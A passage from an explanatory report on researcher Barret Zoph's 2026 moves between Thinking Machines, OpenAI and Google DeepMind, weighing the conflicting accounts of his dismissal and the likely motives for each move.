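The events took three days, starting on Monday 12 January, when the researcher Sam Schoenholz asked Murati to join a meeting with Zoph and Luke Metz, another co-founder. All four had worked together at OpenAI. Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*, a reprinted newspaper article, describes the three men as deeply unhappy with the company's direction. The company was behind its rivals in releasing products and was struggling to raise money on the terms it wanted. According to the Wall Street Journal, Zoph and two others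 argued at the meeting that he should have more decision-making power. In response, Murati asked why he had not been doing his job in recent months.

On Wednesday Murati told an all-staff meeting that she had dismissed Zoph. Metz and Schoenholz resigned on Slack during the meeting. That evening Murati wrote on X that the company had "parted ways" with Zoph and that Soumith Chintala would replace him. About an hour later Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, announced that she had hired Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. Two more researchers left on Thursday, one of them for OpenAI.

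Reports differ on the reasons Murati gave her staff. Kahn and Goldman cite the technology publication Core Memory, which reported that she alleged "unethical conduct". A person familiar with the matter told The Information that she cited poor performance and speaking with competitors. Shopifreaks' *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research* (2026) quotes her as citing "a history of performance, conduct and trust issues". These could all be parts of one explanation, but the company has published no evidence for any of them.

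Zoph had probably been talking to OpenAI, a competitor, before his dismissal. OpenAI's Simo wrote on X that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks", which means it began before he was dismissed. These talks do not show that he gave OpenAI secrets. eWEEK's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders* states as fact that Zoph had shared confidential company information with competitors, but it attributes this only to unnamed sources, and the claim remains unverified.

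Simo gave OpenAI's version in a memo to staff, which Kahn and Goldman quote from a Bloomberg report. She wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati had fired him on Wednesday. She wrote of the allegations against him, "We do not share these concerns." She did not explain what OpenAI had looked into before reaching that view.

Zoph told the Wall Street Journal that the company dismissed him "only after it learned I would be leaving". He said it had never cited performance or unethical conduct to him as the reason, and called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory". His denial concerns only what the company told him, so it can be true even if Murati gave those reasons to her staff.

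The accounts agree more on the timing of Zoph's dismissal than on the motive. Simo and Zoph both say that Murati knew he might leave before she dismissed him, and no published version of her account contradicts them. His plan to leave may well have prompted her decision. Her complaints could still be genuine, since the Wall Street Journal's sources said she had been worried about his productivity for months. She may have tolerated the problem until she learned that he was talking to a rival.

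Both companies also had an interest in how the story was reported. Thinking Machines was trying to reassure investors, several of whom told The Information that the announcement had completely surprised them, and OpenAI was defending a senior appointment. Without documents or an independent inquiry, there is no good basis for deciding whether Murati's stated reasons were the real ones.

### Selling AI to businesses

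Zoph returned to OpenAI in a different job. In an announcement reproduced by Dataconomy, Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, wrote that Zoph would report to her and that Metz and Schoenholz would report to him. Mark Chen, who had become head of research when Zoph first left, was not in that line of management.

About a week later OpenAI put him in charge of its enterprise business, which sells AI to companies and other organisations. Szkutak (2026), in *OpenAI is coming for those sweet enterprise dollars in 2026*, attributed the news to an internal memo obtained by The Information. The job was very important to OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Field, the company had promised to drop "side quests" and focus on its main sources of revenue, such as enterprise customers and coding. Shopifreaks describes Zoph's work more narrowly, as selling Codex, OpenAI's coding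 tool, to businesses.

Leading sales was an unusual job for Zoph, who had spent his career in research, but a researcher could help judge what OpenAI could promise business customers. They often want a model that follows their rules, handles their documents and uses their software, and these are largely post-training problems. But the job also involves prices, contracts and managing a sales force, and he had no public record in any of these.

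No published figure shows how well he did. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, reported rapid growth in Codex users in early March, and OpenAI was presenting Codex as a way to bring AI agents into businesses. This growth is weak evidence of Zoph's performance because he had been in charge of enterprise for only about six weeks, Thibault Sottiaux led the Codex product team, and the user count does not show how many were business customers or what they paid.

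The management around him also changed quickly. OpenAI already had a chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, and its public statements did not make clear how her responsibilities related to Zoph's. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported in April that Brad Lightcap was stepping down as chief operating officer. His new duties included overseeing a joint venture with private equity firms to sell software to businesses. Simo, Zoph's manager, went on leave at the same time, and Dresser filled in for her and Lightcap.

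In August, after Zoph had gone, Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) reported that Dresser was leaving too, less than a year after her appointment. Dali Rajic, from the cybersecurity company Wiz, succeeded her, and Brockman was taking on more of the company's day-to-day management. With this much turnover, even good sales figures for the first half of 2026 would be hard to credit to one person.

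### The exit in June and the move to Google

Zoph left OpenAI in June 2026, five months after returning. He posted a goodbye message on the company's Slack, and OpenAI confirmed his departure to Field without giving a reason. Zoph did not immediately respond to her request for comment. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) described the departure as unexplained, and it remains so.

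The reorganisation at OpenAI might have contributed to his second departure. Zoph had joined to work for Simo, who was on leave by April, and other executives now shared responsibility for selling to businesses. He might also have wanted to return to research. Nobody involved has confirmed either explanation, and no report has connected this exit with the allegations from January.

On 26 August Zoph announced that he was joining Google DeepMind as a vice president of research. According to Shopifreaks, Google hired him to work on Gemini's post-training and reinforcement learning. He was returning to his own field and, in a sense, to his first employer in it, Google Brain, which Google had merged with DeepMind in 2023.

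He arrived during a reorganisation. Earlier that month, Demis Hassabis had stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive. Pichai and Hassabis told staff about new roles for Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, another DeepMind leader, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat reported that Google was also moving some teams from DeepMind into the main company.

A simple explanation for Zoph's appointment is that Google needed experienced people. In June it had lost two of its best-known researchers within days of each other. Noam Shazeer, Zoph's co-author on *Switch Transformers*, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. Zoph had run post-training for ChatGPT, and few researchers had done so for a product that large. The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* instead interprets his appointment as an attempt to keep DeepMind's research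 together while the organisation shifted towards products. This is speculation, and it fits his job only loosely, because post-training Gemini is product work as much as research.

The Next Web noted that nobody had named the team Zoph would work with or published his exact duties. No later news of his work at Google has been found.

### Pay, computing power and product plans

Zoph has said little about his motives, so journalists have offered general explanations for why researchers change companies. Kahn and Goldman discuss several reasons why young AI companies lose staff, chiefly pay, access to computing power and unclear product plans.

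A former OpenAI researcher said that the January departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", and that OpenAI was offering some people "insane packages" to return. Larger companies can pay more in cash. OpenAI's planned share sale also meant that its staff might be able to sell their shares sooner than they could at a new company.

But people at Thinking Machines had turned down money before. Palazzolo reports in *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati* that Meta offered several Thinking Machines researchers sizable packages in the summer of 2025, and all of them refused. The Next Web also doubts that pay fully explains the departure, because the founders' shares were already worth so much. Each 1% of the company was worth $120 million at July's valuation and would have been worth $500 million at a $50 billion valuation, before allowing for any new shares.

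Those were paper values, however, and the company had not completed the new funding round. Someone who doubted it would succeed could reasonably have preferred OpenAI's shares. Pay may have influenced Zoph in January, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and neither his stake in Thinking Machines nor OpenAI's offer to him is public.

Pay is a less obvious explanation for the move to Google. Axios pointed out that shares in OpenAI and Anthropic could rise further than those of listed companies. Zoph left OpenAI before its share sale and joined a company that had been listed for more than twenty years. But Google's shares are easy to sell, and Kahn and Goldman report that it has offered AI researchers large share packages that they could partly cash in within months. The terms of Zoph's contract with Google are also private.

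Computing power doesn't explain much about Zoph's move in January. A young company may struggle to buy enough chips, which is a good reason for someone who trains models to leave, but Zoph left to run sales. Computing power is a more plausible explanation for his move in August, when he returned to research at a company that designs its own AI chips and so depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do.

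Unclear product plans are the best-documented reason for his discontent at Thinking Machines. The reprinted newspaper article describes the three men's unhappiness with the company's direction, and Kahn and Goldman's source separately said staff were frustrated about where its products were going. The company did plan to release a voice assistant and its own models later in 2026, The Decoder reported. Kahn and Goldman's source also said the problems had recently eased, so they may not have been decisive.

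The dispute over power also fits what happened next. Zoph had asked for more authority at Thinking Machines, and OpenAI gave him one of its most important businesses, with Metz and Schoenholz working under him. Kahn and Goldman suggest that his reporting to Simo may show an interest in building products, but they also cite their source's suspicion that Simo mainly wanted to disrupt a rival's fundraising. Both could be true, since one concerns his motives and the other OpenAI's. If he did prefer commercial work, the preference did not last, because he was back in research by the end of August.

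There is no evidence that safety concerns drove any of these moves. Several researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 cited such concerns, most prominently Jan Leike, who had co-led its work on controlling future, more capable systems. Zoph did not when he left that year, and he later returned to help the company sell its models.
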